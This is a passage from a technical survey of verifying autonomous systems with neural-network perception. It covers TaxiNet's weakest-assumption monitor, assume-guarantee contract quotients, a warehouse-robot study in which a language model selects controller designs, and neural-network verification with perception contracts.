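> When the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right and turned more than 11.66 degrees to the right, the network reports "right, turned right", "right, straight" or "centre, turned right".

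The third option lets the network report that an aircraft 7 metres from the line is within 2.7 metres of it, as long as the network also reports the heading as turned right. The controller steers left in either case.

A network that meets all these requirements also meets the full assumption. Developers can check the requirements on labelled pictures in any order, whereas the full assumption applies to sequences. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industry partner was using the requirements to help decide what to require of the network. They also suggest training a network to avoid only the forbidden reports, which might leave it more freedom to learn, but they did not try this.

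### When the true position is unknown

The aircraft needs the network because its true position is unknown during operation. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore generate a second assumption that refers only to the network's estimates. This assumption can run as a monitor that stops the system or hands control to a pilot when an estimate violates it.

In the three-position example, if the aircraft starts in the centre, a monitor can still determine its position. After a report of "left", the aircraft moves to the right edge, so a second "left" immediately afterwards would take it off the taxiway. The numbers of "left" and "right" reports so far must therefore never differ by more than one.

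If the aircraft could start in any of the three positions, the monitor would have to allow only "centre", since "left" and "right" are each dangerous in one of the positions. It would stop an aircraft at the left edge even when the network correctly reported "left". This is why an assumption that refers to fewer kinds of label is generally more restrictive. For some systems, no sequence of estimates is guaranteed to be safe, so the assumption allows none.

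TaxiNet's monitor avoids this problem because the model has a fixed starting point and each command has only one result. The monitor has seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can reach, so it tracks the aircraft by adding up its movements. It is reliable only if the real aircraft moves as the model predicts. If a gust pushes the aircraft in the three-position example from the centre to the right edge, the monitor still has it in the centre. It therefore accepts a false report of "left", and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Engineers could include gusts in the model, but the monitor would then have to allow for several possible positions and would forbid more reports.

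### How often TaxiNet breaks the assumption

Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated TaxiNet's error rates from 11,108 pictures and used PRISM, a tool that calculates probabilities in transition systems, to find how often the monitor would intervene. They also used PRISM to confirm that the modelled system never breaks its safety limits with the monitor running. The probability of a forbidden report approached 1 as the run grew longer for both versions of the network they tried, but more slowly for the more accurate version. Păsăreanu describes the monitor as safe but says it prevents the system from operating once the network breaks the assumption.

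At the error rates published for one version, this happens quickly. About 26 percent of reports are forbidden when the aircraft is on the right and turned right, compared with about 3 percent when it is on the left and turned left. Starting from the centre, the chance of at least one forbidden report is about 8 percent within two cycles and 49 percent within ten. These figures are calculated assuming that position and heading errors are independent of each other and that each picture's errors are independent of the last. Such frequent interruptions would be hard to predict from TaxiNet's average errors, which Pasareanu gives as 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees.

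A forbidden report also ends the run in the PRISM model, which treats stopping as immediate and safe. A real aircraft needs room to stop, so its monitor would need a margin like the one calculated earlier for the position monitor. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) studies a filter on a controller's actions. Its safety bound depends on a comparable assumption, that the system never reaches certain "stuck" states, for which the proof cannot give a lower bound on safety.

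### The model's movements and the aircraft's

In the TaxiNet model, an aircraft that is heading "straight" and is commanded to go straight stays in the same position interval. A network that always reported "centre, straight" would therefore satisfy the assumption. On a real taxiway, an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second and pointing 1 degree off the line drifts about 9 centimetres sideways every second. It would leave the taxiway after about a minute and a half, and the monitor would have accepted every report.

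This is a serious gap, since the theorem guarantees only the safety of the modelled system. To close it, the model would have to include every movement a real aircraft could make from anywhere within an interval. That would make the result of each command uncertain and the estimates-only monitor more restrictive. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) similarly criticises existing approaches to modelling perception error for not considering the mismatch between discrete models and continuous movement.

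Dividing the taxiway more finely brings the model closer to real movement, but at a cost. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured this on a laptop for the estimates-only assumption, keeping three headings throughout:

| Position intervals | States in the controller and dynamics model | States in the assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 31 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.4 s |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
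| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 s |

The assumption grows by three states per interval and stays small enough for a monitor. The model grows roughly with the square of the number of intervals. The last step takes 28 times as long for a model about four times as large. Using finer headings or adding a variable such as speed would multiply the states again. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest grouping reports that lead to the same decision, which would help in a system like TaxiNet's, where the controller has only three commands.

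*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) works with continuous movement instead. It checks whether an aircraft or robot stays safe until a fixed time under the worst combination of estimation errors and outside disturbances. This addresses the drift problem directly, but it tests a controller against errors and does not produce a list of forbidden reports.

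### A requirement that the network does not meet

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption, because the proof would need a model of the camera and its surroundings. The measured error rates also suggest that TaxiNet does not satisfy it. Developers can still use the assumption to decide which errors to remove first, such as those on the right side of the taxiway.

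*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier approach, proposed in 2018, that starts from the network. It proves what the network does for certain groups of inputs and turns the results into a contract. The network is certain to satisfy this contract, but the contract may be too weak to make the system safe. The weakest assumption is strong enough to make the system safe by construction, though the network may not meet it. If developers retrain the network, the assumption stays the same, but they need new evidence that the network meets it.

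A network either satisfies the assumption or doesn't, so the assumption cannot show how dangerous an occasional violation is. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to calculate probabilities instead. The team, which includes three of the four people behind the original method, sorted TaxiNet's pictures by light. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 percent of bright pictures and 53.87 percent of dark ones. For an aircraft that very probably started on the line and heading straight, the worst-case probability of straying too far from the line over 40 steps without a monitor was 3 percent in bright light and 55 percent in the dark. The dark pictures would probably also trigger a monitor often.

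Another response is to correct a bad estimate and continue operating. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) takes this approach. It starts by assuming that some controller, given perfect estimates, would keep the system within a safe set of states, a condition much like the perfect-perception check.

### Sharing a requirement between two networks

Pasareanu lists systems with several perception components, such as a camera and a laser scanner, as future work. Analyzing these systems would require dividing the overall assumption into a separate assumption for each component. TaxiNet's requirements show why this is difficult.

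Suppose one network estimated the position and another the heading. When the aircraft is on the right and turned right, the requirement allows three pairs of reports:

| | Heading network reports "straight" | Heading network reports "turned right" |
|---|---|---|
| **Position network reports "centre"** | Forbidden | Allowed |
| **Position network reports "right"** | Allowed | Allowed |

Either network may make the error shown for it in the table if the other is correct, but they may not both do so at once. Separate requirements for each network cannot express this exactly. The integrator could require the position network to be correct and let the heading network report "straight", or require the heading network to be correct and let the position network report "centre". Both choices are safe, but each rules out a pair of reports that the system can tolerate. The better choice depends on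 which network is easier to improve, which the model of the controller and aircraft does not include.

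## Computing a missing component's requirement from its neighbours

Păsăreanu and colleagues used finite models of the controller and the aircraft to work out what TaxiNet must never report. Integrators often have contracts for the neighbouring components instead of such models. They can calculate a contract for the missing component from those contracts and the system's contract, using a formula called the quotient. AGREE, by comparison, checks contracts that engineers have already written for every component.

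The problem is common in industry. Íncer Romeo, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and colleagues note in *Quotient for Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2018) that carmakers generally replace as few components as possible from one design to the next. Whoever builds a new component needs a requirement that fits the existing ones, and engineers usually arrive at it by rules of thumb.

### The quotient

Let (A1, G1) be the contract for the whole system and (A2, G2) the contract of the component that already exists. If there are several, (A2, G2) is their composition. The missing component then has this contract:

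```
assumption:   A1 ∩ G2
guarantee:    (G1 ∩ A2) ∪ ¬(A1 ∩ G2)
```

Each letter stands for a set of behaviours, where a behaviour is a record of every signal in the system over time. The symbol ∩ means "and", ∪ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The missing component may assume that the system's surroundings are as agreed and that its neighbour keeps its guarantee. It must ensure that the system's guarantee and its neighbour's assumption both hold. The part after ∪ means that neither requirement applies if the missing component's own assumption fails.

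The formula needs contracts in "saturated" form, where the guarantee is "either the assumption fails, or the component behaves as promised". Saturating a contract does not change which components satisfy it, but it makes G2 true whenever A2 fails. So if a component breaks its neighbour's assumption, the neighbour's resulting failure does not release that component from its own requirement.

Íncer Romeo and colleagues show that a contract (A', G') completes the system exactly when it meets three conditions:

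```
A1 and G'  ⇒  A2     the new component keeps its neighbour's assumption
A1 and G2  ⇒  A'     it accepts whatever the neighbour may do
G2 and G'  ⇒  G1     together they secure the system's guarantee
```

The quotient is the least restrictive contract that meets all three. Any other contract that completes the system refines it, so the quotient leaves a supplier as much freedom as any safe requirement could.

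In the AGREE example, the speed planner sent commands of up to 11 metres per second to a brake controller whose contract covered only speeds up to 10. If the planner had not been built yet, the quotient would require the aircraft to stop within 50 metres, as the system's contract does, and the speed command to lie between 0 and 10. The brake controller ensures the stopping distance when the speed command is in range, so the planner only has to keep the command in range. The faulty planner would have failed this requirement before integration.

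In the same example, the planner's requirement allows a speed of 8 metres per second on a taxiway with a limit of 3, because the system's contract covers only the stopping distance. The quotient adds what the neighbours need, but it cannot add system requirements that are missing from the contract.

### Signals outside the component's interface

The stopping distance was easy to remove from the planner's requirement. In larger systems, the formula often leaves the requirement with signals that the missing component neither reads nor sets, which a supplier cannot test against. Deleting these signals is unsafe because other conditions tie them to signals the component controls.

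*Pacti* (2023) describes a tool that computes a refinement of the quotient using only the missing component's inputs and outputs. The tool originally handled simple logic and linear arithmetic, without a notion of time. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extends it to a class of formulas about sequences of events.

Their example is a car with automatic emergency braking. The car must still be at least 1 metre from an obstacle after one second of driving, so with an obstacle 6 metres ahead it can travel at no more than 5 metres per second. The car follows speed commands only to within 0.5 metres per second, so the component that issues them must command no more than 4.5 metres per second.

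The computed requirement can be stricter than necessary. Narter and colleagues give a small example in which their method returns a requirement that no component could meet, even though a usable one exists. The calculation can also be slow. On one family of true-or-false problems, removing two signals took 0.06 seconds, removing six took 27 seconds, and removing eight took more than ten minutes. Problems in linear arithmetic took less than 0.8 seconds for up to eight signals.

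### SysML v2 requirements as contracts

In SysML v2, a requirement is an element of the model with a subject, assumed constraints and required constraints. The speed planner's requirement could look like this:

```
requirement def SpeedPlannerRequirement {
    subject planner : SpeedPlanner;
    assume constraint
        { planner.limit >= 0.0 and planner.limit <= 10.0 }
    require constraint
        { planner.speed >= 0.0 and planner.speed <= 10.0 }
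}
```

Under the SysML v2 standard, a requirement means that if all its assumed constraints are true, all its required constraints must be true. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026) point out in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* that such a requirement is a saturated contract. The quotient of two SysML v2 requirements is therefore another SysML v2 requirement. Engineers can store it in the architecture model and link it to the system requirement it comes from and the component that must satisfy it.

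A separate program has to do the calculation, because SysML v2 has no operation for composing requirements or computing a quotient. Its "Refinement" label only marks that one element depends on another. A specialised version of a requirement is not necessarily a refinement, since it may add assumptions and so accept fewer environments.

Tools may also interpret the implication differently. *Requirement constraints*, a documentation page from the tool vendor No Magic, says that a requirement is satisfied only when both its assumed and its required constraints are true, whereas under the standard's implication, a requirement whose assumption fails is satisfied automatically. An integrator should check which rule the tool applies before using the quotient.

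### What ideal stand-ins cannot reveal

To test a component before its neighbours are available, developers often connect it to stand-ins, which are simple models of the missing parts. A stand-in for the brake controller might stop the aircraft within 50 metres whatever speed it receives. The planner that sends 11 metres per second would pass every test with this stand-in, because the stand-in has no assumption that the planner could violate.

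Damera and colleagues call a requirement "mission-only" if it asks for the system's guarantee but assumes ideal neighbours, whose reports are always exact and current. A component that meets this requirement can still break the system in two ways. It may ignore the possible error in a neighbour's reports, as when a robot that must stay at least 0.40 metres from a person lets the reported distance fall to 0.40 metres, although the report may be 0.30 metres too high. It may also violate a neighbour's assumption, for example by turning too fast for the camera to locate people accurately.

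They prove that this can happen whenever the system has a behaviour in which the surroundings stay within the agreed limits, the neighbours keep their contracts but are not ideal, and the mission still fails. Some component then meets the mission-only requirement and produces exactly that behaviour.

Suppose one component is always safe, and a second behaves identically except when its neighbours are less than ideal, when it can fail. Tests with ideal stand-ins for the neighbours never create those conditions, so the two components give identical results in every such test, however many tests the developers run and whatever property they check.

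The theorem does not show how often this happens with real components. The component in the proof is only a set of behaviours, and it might be impossible to build because its outputs may depend on future inputs. The theorem is more useful for designing better tests. To find ignored tolerances, developers need stand-ins that are as inaccurate and as slow as the contracts allow. Broken assumptions can be easier to find, because a turning rate above the limit is visible in the component's own output. Ideal stand-ins may be enough to find them, provided that the component turns too fast during the test and somebody checks its turning rate against the limit listed in the quotient.

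### A warehouse robot without a controller

Damera and colleagues tried the method on a simulated warehouse robot. The robot drives along a 12-metre route to a dock while a worker crosses its path, timed so that the two would meet if the robot never gave way. The robot may not exceed 0.5 metres per second or come within 0.40 metres of the worker. It has 90 seconds to stop within 0.10 metres of the dock and within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of the correct heading.

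Every part of the robot was fixed except the local controller, which sets the robot's speed and turning rate 20 times a second. A language model had to write the controller as ordinary code, and the model did not run on the robot. The closest thing to a learned component in the control loop was the camera detector that finds people, which was fixed and had a declared error limit. The experiment therefore tested how to build code around such a detector, not how to specify a missing network.

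The contracts of the three neighbours, slightly shortened, were:

| Component | Assumption about the controller | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception (camera and laser scanner) | Turns at no more than 0.8 rad/s while a person is in view | Reports are at most 0.40 s old and overstate the distance to a person in view by at most 0.30 m |
| Localization | Turns at no more than 1.0 rad/s in the 2 s before every stop | At rest, the position is right to within 0.05 m and the heading to within 0.03 rad; while moving, the position is right to within 0.50 m |
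| Drive | Turns at no more than 1.0 rad/s | The robot moves at most 0.02 m further than its commands imply |

The limit for perception exists because the camera image and the laser scan no longer line up when the robot turns quickly.

The quotient of these contracts refers to the true distance to the worker, which the controller never sees. Damera and colleagues therefore wrote a stricter requirement that uses only the reported distance, and proved that it is sufficient. The controller has to keep this margin until it reaches the dock:

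```
reported distance  ≥  0.40     required clearance
                    + 0.30     perception error
                    + 0.02     drive tolerance
                    + 0.02     tolerance for the worker's movement
                    + v × t    the robot's own movement
                    + 1.5 × t  the worker's movement
```

Here v is the robot's highest recent speed command, and t is the time from the observation to the controller's next decision. When the report is 0.40 seconds old and the next decision is 0.05 seconds away, a robot at full speed needs a reported distance of 1.64 metres, compared with 0.40 metres under the mission-only requirement.

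The stricter requirement also tightens the docking tolerance. The estimated position has to be within 0.05 metres of the dock, because the estimate may be wrong by another 0.05 metres. The rest of the requirement consists of the three turning limits from the table, none of which are in the mission-only version.

The limit on turning before a stop reveals a weakness of the algebra. The formula does not check whether a component could obey its contract without foresight, and a controller may not know two seconds in advance that it will have to stop. To check that the requirement was achievable, Damera and colleagues wrote a reference controller that never turns faster than 0.8 radians per second, and it met the whole requirement.

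### Choosing from 384 designs

Damera and colleagues gave the language model, a version of Qwen with 27 billion parameters, the task in three forms: one with the derived requirement, one with the mission-only requirement, and one with a plain-language description of the system's requirement and the neighbours' limits. For each form, they first asked the model to write a complete controller, and then a "governor", which adjusts the commands of an existing program that follows the route but ignores people. The model had six attempts at each, with feedback on the tests it failed, and none of its programs passed.

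They therefore gave it 384 ready-made governors to choose from. The study's main results are about this choice, so they provide little evidence on whether a better requirement helps a language model write a controller.

In the table, "safe" means that a design met the system's requirement in a simple simulation with 482 scenarios when the neighbours performed as badly as their contracts allow.

| Requirement | Stand-ins in the test | Designs that passed | Safe | Unsafe |
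|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derived | At the limits of their contracts | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Mission-only | Ideal | 112 | 24 | 88 |

The rows are harder to compare because they differ in the stand-ins as well as the requirement. A team without the quotient could also have set its stand-ins to the contract limits in the tests and checked the system's requirement directly. That check would have rejected all 88 unsafe designs, because a design is defined as unsafe if it fails it.

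The plain-language task came close to this. The model chose a safe design, but an unsafe one could not have passed, because the tests used stand-ins at the contract limits and checked the system's requirement. Much of the benefit may come from having the neighbours' contracts and testing at their limits. The study does not separate this from the benefit of the quotient, which gives the designer a requirement in terms of the component's own signals.

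With the derived requirement, the model chose one of the 12 safe designs. Its first choice with the mission-only requirement was also safe. Damera and colleagues then repeated the mission-only request 20 times with new random seeds, and three of the choices were unsafe. They used the first unsafe choice in the next experiment.

### Thirty ordinary runs and a difficult one

The chosen designs then controlled the robot in a detailed simulation that ran its actual perception, localization and drive software. Damera and colleagues also ran two controllers of their own, the reference controller and one that followed the mission-only requirement literally. The second controller braked on the reported distance with a small allowance and turned at up to 1.9 radians per second.

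| Controller | Ordinary runs that met the system's requirement | Runs at the difficult setting | Closest approach to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen with the derived requirement | 30 of 30 | 4 of 4 | 1.42 m |
| Chosen with the mission-only requirement, first choice | 30 of 30 | Not run | 1.57 m |
| Chosen with the mission-only requirement, unsafe choice | 30 of 30 | 16 of 22 | 0.14 m |
| Chosen with the plain-language task | 30 of 30 | Not run | 1.22 m |
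| Reference | 30 of 30 | Not run | 1.56 m |
| Literal mission-only controller | 0 of 30 | Not run | Contact in 29 runs |

Ordinary runs exposed the literal controller immediately but did not distinguish the unsafe choice from the safe ones. Damera and colleagues therefore searched for an unusually difficult setting that the contracts still allow. They put the position estimate at the limit of its error, made the worker appear further away than she was, and had her cross at 0.6 metres per second. The unsafe design came too close in 6 of 22 runs, although every neighbour met its contract. It reached the dock in all 22, so a test that checked only for arrival would have passed every run.

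The rate of 6 in 22 applies only to that setting and does not predict how often the design would fail in a warehouse. The comparison is also uneven, because the safe design had only four runs in that setting. A design that fails in 6 of 22 runs on average would have about a 28 percent chance of passing four in a row. The distances are more convincing, since the safe design never came within 1.4 metres of the worker.

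Thirty runs without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the probability of failure is at most 0.095, or nearly one run in ten. If a robot fails with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent runs is (1 − p)^N, which is 5 percent when p = 0.095 and N = 30. The unsafe design passed the same 30 runs, so the same bound applies to it.

The general formula for 95 percent confidence is:

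```
p  ≤  1 − 0.05^(1/N)
```

Lowering the bound to 1 percent would take 299 runs without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1 percent would take 2,995. The result also holds only for runs drawn in the same way, with the same range of walking speeds and crossing points. If workers in a real warehouse sometimes stop halfway or turn back, the bound does not cover those cases.

Damera and colleagues also repeated any run in which an overloaded computer made the controller miss more than 200 deadlines. Repeating these runs is reasonable for comparing designs, but the computer on a real robot can become overloaded too.

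### A false arrival at the dock

Damera and colleagues also tested the turning limits, using a controller that spins at 1.2 radians per second and then holds still before docking. The localization software guarantees an accurate position at rest only if the robot has turned at no more than 1.0 radians per second beforehand. With ideal stand-ins, the controller met the mission-only requirement in every scenario. It failed the derived requirement each time because it exceeded the turning limit.

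In the detailed simulation, the robot stopped 0.26 metres from the dock in all nine runs, well outside the 0.10-metre tolerance. Each time, its estimated position was in the dock, and the system reported success. With the reference controller, the robot docked correctly in the same nine situations.

This failure would be hard to trace without contracts, because the wrong value comes from the localization software and the controller appears to respond to it correctly. Damera and colleagues assign such a failure to the component that first broke the other's assumption, which here is the controller. In a project with several suppliers, this rule would determine which one has to make the repair.

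The turning limits also revealed a mistake by the researchers. Their first reference controller turned at 1.9 radians per second. It passed the mission-only tests but failed the derived requirement, so they reduced its limit to 0.8 radians per second.

### Changing a neighbour's contract

An engineer could write the neighbours' limits into a task by hand, but would then have to update the list whenever a neighbour changes and could easily miss an update. Damera and colleagues tested the effect of changing one contract and recomputing the requirement, using 288 of the 384 governors and an earlier set of 98 scenarios.

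| Change | Safe designs | Passed the derived requirement | Passed the mission-only requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 12 | 120 |
| Reports up to 0.80 s old instead of 0.40 s | 12 | 0 | 120 |
| Reports at most 0.20 s old | 24 | 12 | 120 |
| Position at rest right to within 0.20 m instead of 0.05 m | 0 | 0 | 120 |

In the last row, the position estimate is accurate only to within 0.20 metres, so the robot cannot be guaranteed to stop within 0.10 metres of the dock, and no design is safe. An integrator who recomputed the requirement would learn this before anyone built a controller. The mission-only tests still passed the same 120 designs, because those tests assume an exact position.

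The table also shows that the stricter wording rejects safe designs. The original quotient, which uses the true distance, accepted exactly the safe designs in every row. The version for the controller's own signals rejected half of the safe designs with the original contracts, and all 12 when the reports became slower. Its margin adds up the worst case of every error, and at full speed it grows from 1.64 to 2.44 metres when reports may be 0.80 seconds old. The integrator might conclude that the slower camera is unusable, although 12 of the available designs would work with it.

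### Where the limits came from

Every result so far depends on the numbers in the contracts, which Damera and colleagues wrote themselves. Some of these numbers follow from the design, such as the turning rate at which the drive reaches its maximum. Others come from measurements, such as the limit on how fast any part of the worker's body approaches. The fastest approach in the recorded runs was 1.385 metres per second, so they set the limit at 1.5. The contract would not cover a person who swings an arm faster than that.

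They also checked the neighbours against their contracts in calibration runs before testing any of the chosen designs. As a result, they changed four limits and repaired the software that projects camera detections into the robot's surroundings. The localization software exceeded its original limit on heading error during turns, when its estimate lagged by up to 0.229 radians, so the final contract covers heading only when the robot is at rest. Adjusting the contracts this way is sensible, but they now partly describe how these components behaved in this simulator, and the work would have to be redone for a real robot.

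A second experiment showed that a contract can omit a relevant case. Damera and colleagues kept the reference controller fixed and asked the language model to write the part of the perception software that uses the laser scan to locate people the camera has detected. This time the model wrote its own code. The first live run revealed that a laser scan could go missing, which no test scenario had included. The researchers added the case and the model rewrote the code, which then met the system's requirement in all 30 runs.

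The camera detector's own limit deserves the most suspicion. If the detector reports the worker 0.30 metres too far away, the margin covers the error. If it does not recognise her, perhaps because of unusual clothing or poor light, the controller has no distance to act on and the calculation no longer protects her.

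## Showing that a trained network keeps its contract

A derived requirement specifies what TaxiNet must never output, but engineers still have to check the trained network against it. If they do this before integration, they only have to search one component for a fault. They can try to prove that the network meets the requirement for every input in a stated set. They can also measure its errors on labelled images and calculate how those errors would affect the system.

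### Proving a property of a network

Neural-network verification starts with a trained network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. A program called a verifier tries to prove that every input in the set gives an output that meets the condition. If the condition can fail, the verifier looks for a counterexample, which is an input that breaks it. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the statement to prove like this, where f is the network:

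```
for every input x:    P(x)  ⇒  Q(f(x))
```

P describes the input set and Q the output condition, so the statement has the same form as a contract. A very small network shows how the proof works. Its inputs a and b each lie between 0 and 1:

```
h1 = max(0, a − b)
h2 = max(0, b − a)
y  = h1 + h2
```

Suppose the contract requires y to be at most 1.5. A verifier can first calculate a range for each value. Both h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2, which is too wide a range to prove the contract. The verifier then splits the problem into cases. If a is at least b, then h2 is 0 and y is a − b, which is at most 1. The other case gives the same limit, so the contract holds. If the contract required y to be at most 0.8, the verifier would find a counterexample such as a = 1 and b = 0.

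Each unit of the form max(0, …) can double the number of cases. An experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, uses networks with 300 such units each, so each network can have up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Verifiers can rule out many cases at once, but the work still grows quickly with the size of the network. Watson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that verification generally works only for networks of modest size, whereas perception networks have millions or billions of parameters.

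ACAS Xu is the field's oldest benchmark, and it suits the method. Each network takes five numbers as input, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and chooses one of five advisories. One requirement is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. An engineer can write that situation as a range for each of the five numbers.

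Most verifiers accept such conditions in a format called VNN-LIB. A simplified query for the small network would be:

```
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X0) (<= X0 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X1) (<= X1 1.0)))
(assert (> Y0 1.5))
```

The last line negates the guarantee because the verifier searches for an input that satisfies all three lines. If no such input exists, the guarantee holds.

The first version of the format covers only one network at a time, so it cannot directly express a requirement on two networks together, such as that a position network and a heading network must not both be wrong at once. It also does not specify how the verifier should treat rounding. Many verifiers calculate with exact numbers while the deployed network rounds, so an output that barely meets its limit in the proof may exceed it in operation. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a new version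 that allows several networks, declares the type of every number and gives each query a precise mathematical meaning.

The architecture's contract also refers to metres and degrees, while the network usually works with scaled numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the embedding gap. The proof does not cover the conversion code that connects the network to the rest of the system, so a mistake in that code can make a valid proof useless to the integrator.

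### Every image of this taxiway

TaxiNet reads colour pictures of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. If an engineer defined the input set by letting each number take any value from 0 to 255, the set would contain every possible photograph of the taxiway, but also random noise and pictures of unrelated things. A counterexample made of noise would not be useful, because noise has no correct distance from the centre line.

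A narrower set might contain every picture whose pixels are all within two brightness levels of those in a given photograph. A verifier can work with this definition, but the set would exclude a photograph taken from the same spot a minute later if a passing cloud had darkened every pixel by 30 levels.

Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the inputs a network will meet in operation usually have no precise mathematical definition. Researchers commonly substitute small regions around the training images, of which there may be hundreds of millions. Others model the camera, with equations or with a second network that generates images. A proof that relies on such a model covers only the images the model can produce.

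An early proposal was to prove what a verifier can prove and guard against the rest. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, use the example of a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. They divide the requirement into two contracts:

```
brakes and vehicle:   network reports "red"     ⇒  car stops within 3 s
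network:              image in a proven region  ⇒  network gives the region's label
```

The regions come from grouping training inputs that lie close together and have the same correct label. A verifier then checks whether the network gives that label throughout each region. If it doesn't, it may still be possible to rule out particular mistakes. For example, the network might sometimes report a green light as yellow but never as red.

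Păsăreanu and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu and used the traffic light only as an illustration. Starting from about 2.66 million inputs with known answers, they proved 125 regions completely safe and another 52 safe against particular wrong answers. One region contains every input whose five scaled values differ from those at the centre by a total of at most 0.28, and the network always advises "clear of conflict" there.

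The contract gives no guarantee outside the proven regions, so the proposal adds a guard that takes a fail-safe action when an input falls outside them. With camera images, this guard would probably intervene very often, because most new photographs fall outside the small regions around the training images.

### Perception contracts

In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) prove that the system stays safe as long as the errors in the network's estimates stay within permitted limits. They use images to test whether the errors stay within those limits, which avoids having to define the set of images. As with TaxiNet, the permitted error depends on where the vehicle is.

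The method starts with a controller that works when it receives perfect estimates. It also needs an invariant, which is a condition that stays true at every step and implies safety. In their first case study, a car has to stay within 2 metres of the centre of its lane. The invariant uses a single measure, V, of how far the car is from its ideal position and direction:

```
V = √(d² + ψ²)       d = distance from the centre in metres
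                     ψ = angle from the lane's direction in radians

V at the next step  ≤  max(V now, 1)
```

V may therefore grow only while it stays at or below 1. An estimate is acceptable if the controller's response to it preserves the invariant. The examples below are calculated from the published controller and motion equations, for a car that drives parallel to its lane at 2.8 metres per second and reports its heading correctly.

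| True position | Reported position | V now | V after 0.05 s | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m left | 1.2 m left | 1.200 | 1.174 | Yes |
| 1.2 m left | 0.5 m left | 1.200 | 1.189 | Yes |
| 1.2 m left | 0.5 m right | 1.200 | 1.211 | No |
| 0.5 m left | 0.5 m right | 0.500 | 0.511 | Yes |

The estimate in the second row is wrong by 0.7 metres, but the car still steers towards the centre. In the third row, it steers away. The last estimate also puts the car on the wrong side of the line, but V stays below 1. Astorga and colleagues added this threshold because even an excellent network will sometimes misjudge which side of a line a car is on when the car is almost touching it.

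The complete set of acceptable estimates can be too complicated to write down, so a program learns a simpler formula. It proposes a decision tree that accepts every acceptable estimate in the training data. A solver then searches for an estimate that the tree accepts but would break the invariant. If the solver finds one, the program adds it as a negative example and proposes a new tree.

The result is a set of rules for each combination of position and heading. For example, one rule covers a car that is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre and turned slightly towards it. If the position error in metres plus the heading error in radians is below 0.163, the heading error has to be below 0.132 radians, or about 7.6 degrees. Errors are positive when they make the car appear further right, or turned further right, than it is. Positive errors steer this car away from the centre, and the rule does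 not limit errors in the other direction.

For the lane-keeping car, Astorga and colleagues used 24,144 simulated images and a network called LaneNet. They divided the possible positions and headings into 40 regions. With speeds between 2.5 and 3 metres per second, the most detailed version of the method found a contract for all 40. LaneNet's estimates satisfied the contract for every training image in 30 regions. In the other ten, it broke the contract even on some training images, for example when the car was near the edge and faced away from the centre. Developers can use the contract to see where the network needs to improve.

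They then simulated 800 new drives. The contracts correctly separated acceptable from unacceptable estimates 99.89 percent of the time in the 30 regions without bad training images, and 88.57 percent of the time in the other ten. In the second case study, a robot drives between rows of crops 0.76 metres apart. The method found contracts for all 25 regions, and they were correct 100 percent of the time in regions without bad training images and 99.49 percent of the time in the rest.

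These percentages measure how well the contracts sort good estimates from bad ones, and a network that is often wrong could score just as well. Both studies also used simulated images. In some cases the solver returned only false counterexamples, and the researchers accepted the contract although they had not strictly proved it. The safety theorem requires the network to keep its contract in every state the system can reach, which testing a finite number of images cannot establish.

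Testing against a contract can still reveal errors that watching the car would miss. In one simulated image, LaneNet identified a three-lane road as having two lanes. The car still satisfied the invariant at low speed, but the same estimate would have broken it at a higher speed. The estimate therefore violates the contract, which has to hold at every speed in its range.

### Later versions of perception contracts

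Later work extends the contracts to harder systems and to statistical guarantees. *Refining perception contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies them to two aircraft control systems with 6 and 12 state variables, compared with 3 for lane keeping. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses them to find the environmental conditions in which a camera-based landing system remains stable. An integrator could write those conditions into the contract's assumption.

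During operation, a controller has the estimate and needs the set of possible true positions. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2024), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learn a set around each estimate that contains the true value with high probability. They had already applied the idea to a quadcopter's vision system in *Learning-based Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023). *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* also maps the estimate to a set of possible states, then selects one for the controller according to its risk.

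If such a set contains the true position 99 percent of the time, it misses once in every 100 estimates on average, and a camera may supply 100 estimates in a few seconds. Whether the system can tolerate the misses depends on what the controller does next.

### From a confusion matrix to system risk

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculate how TaxiNet's errors affect the aircraft. They begin with a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network gives each answer for each true value. TaxiNet's matrix for heading is:

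| True heading | Reported "turned left" | Reported "straight" | Reported "turned right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
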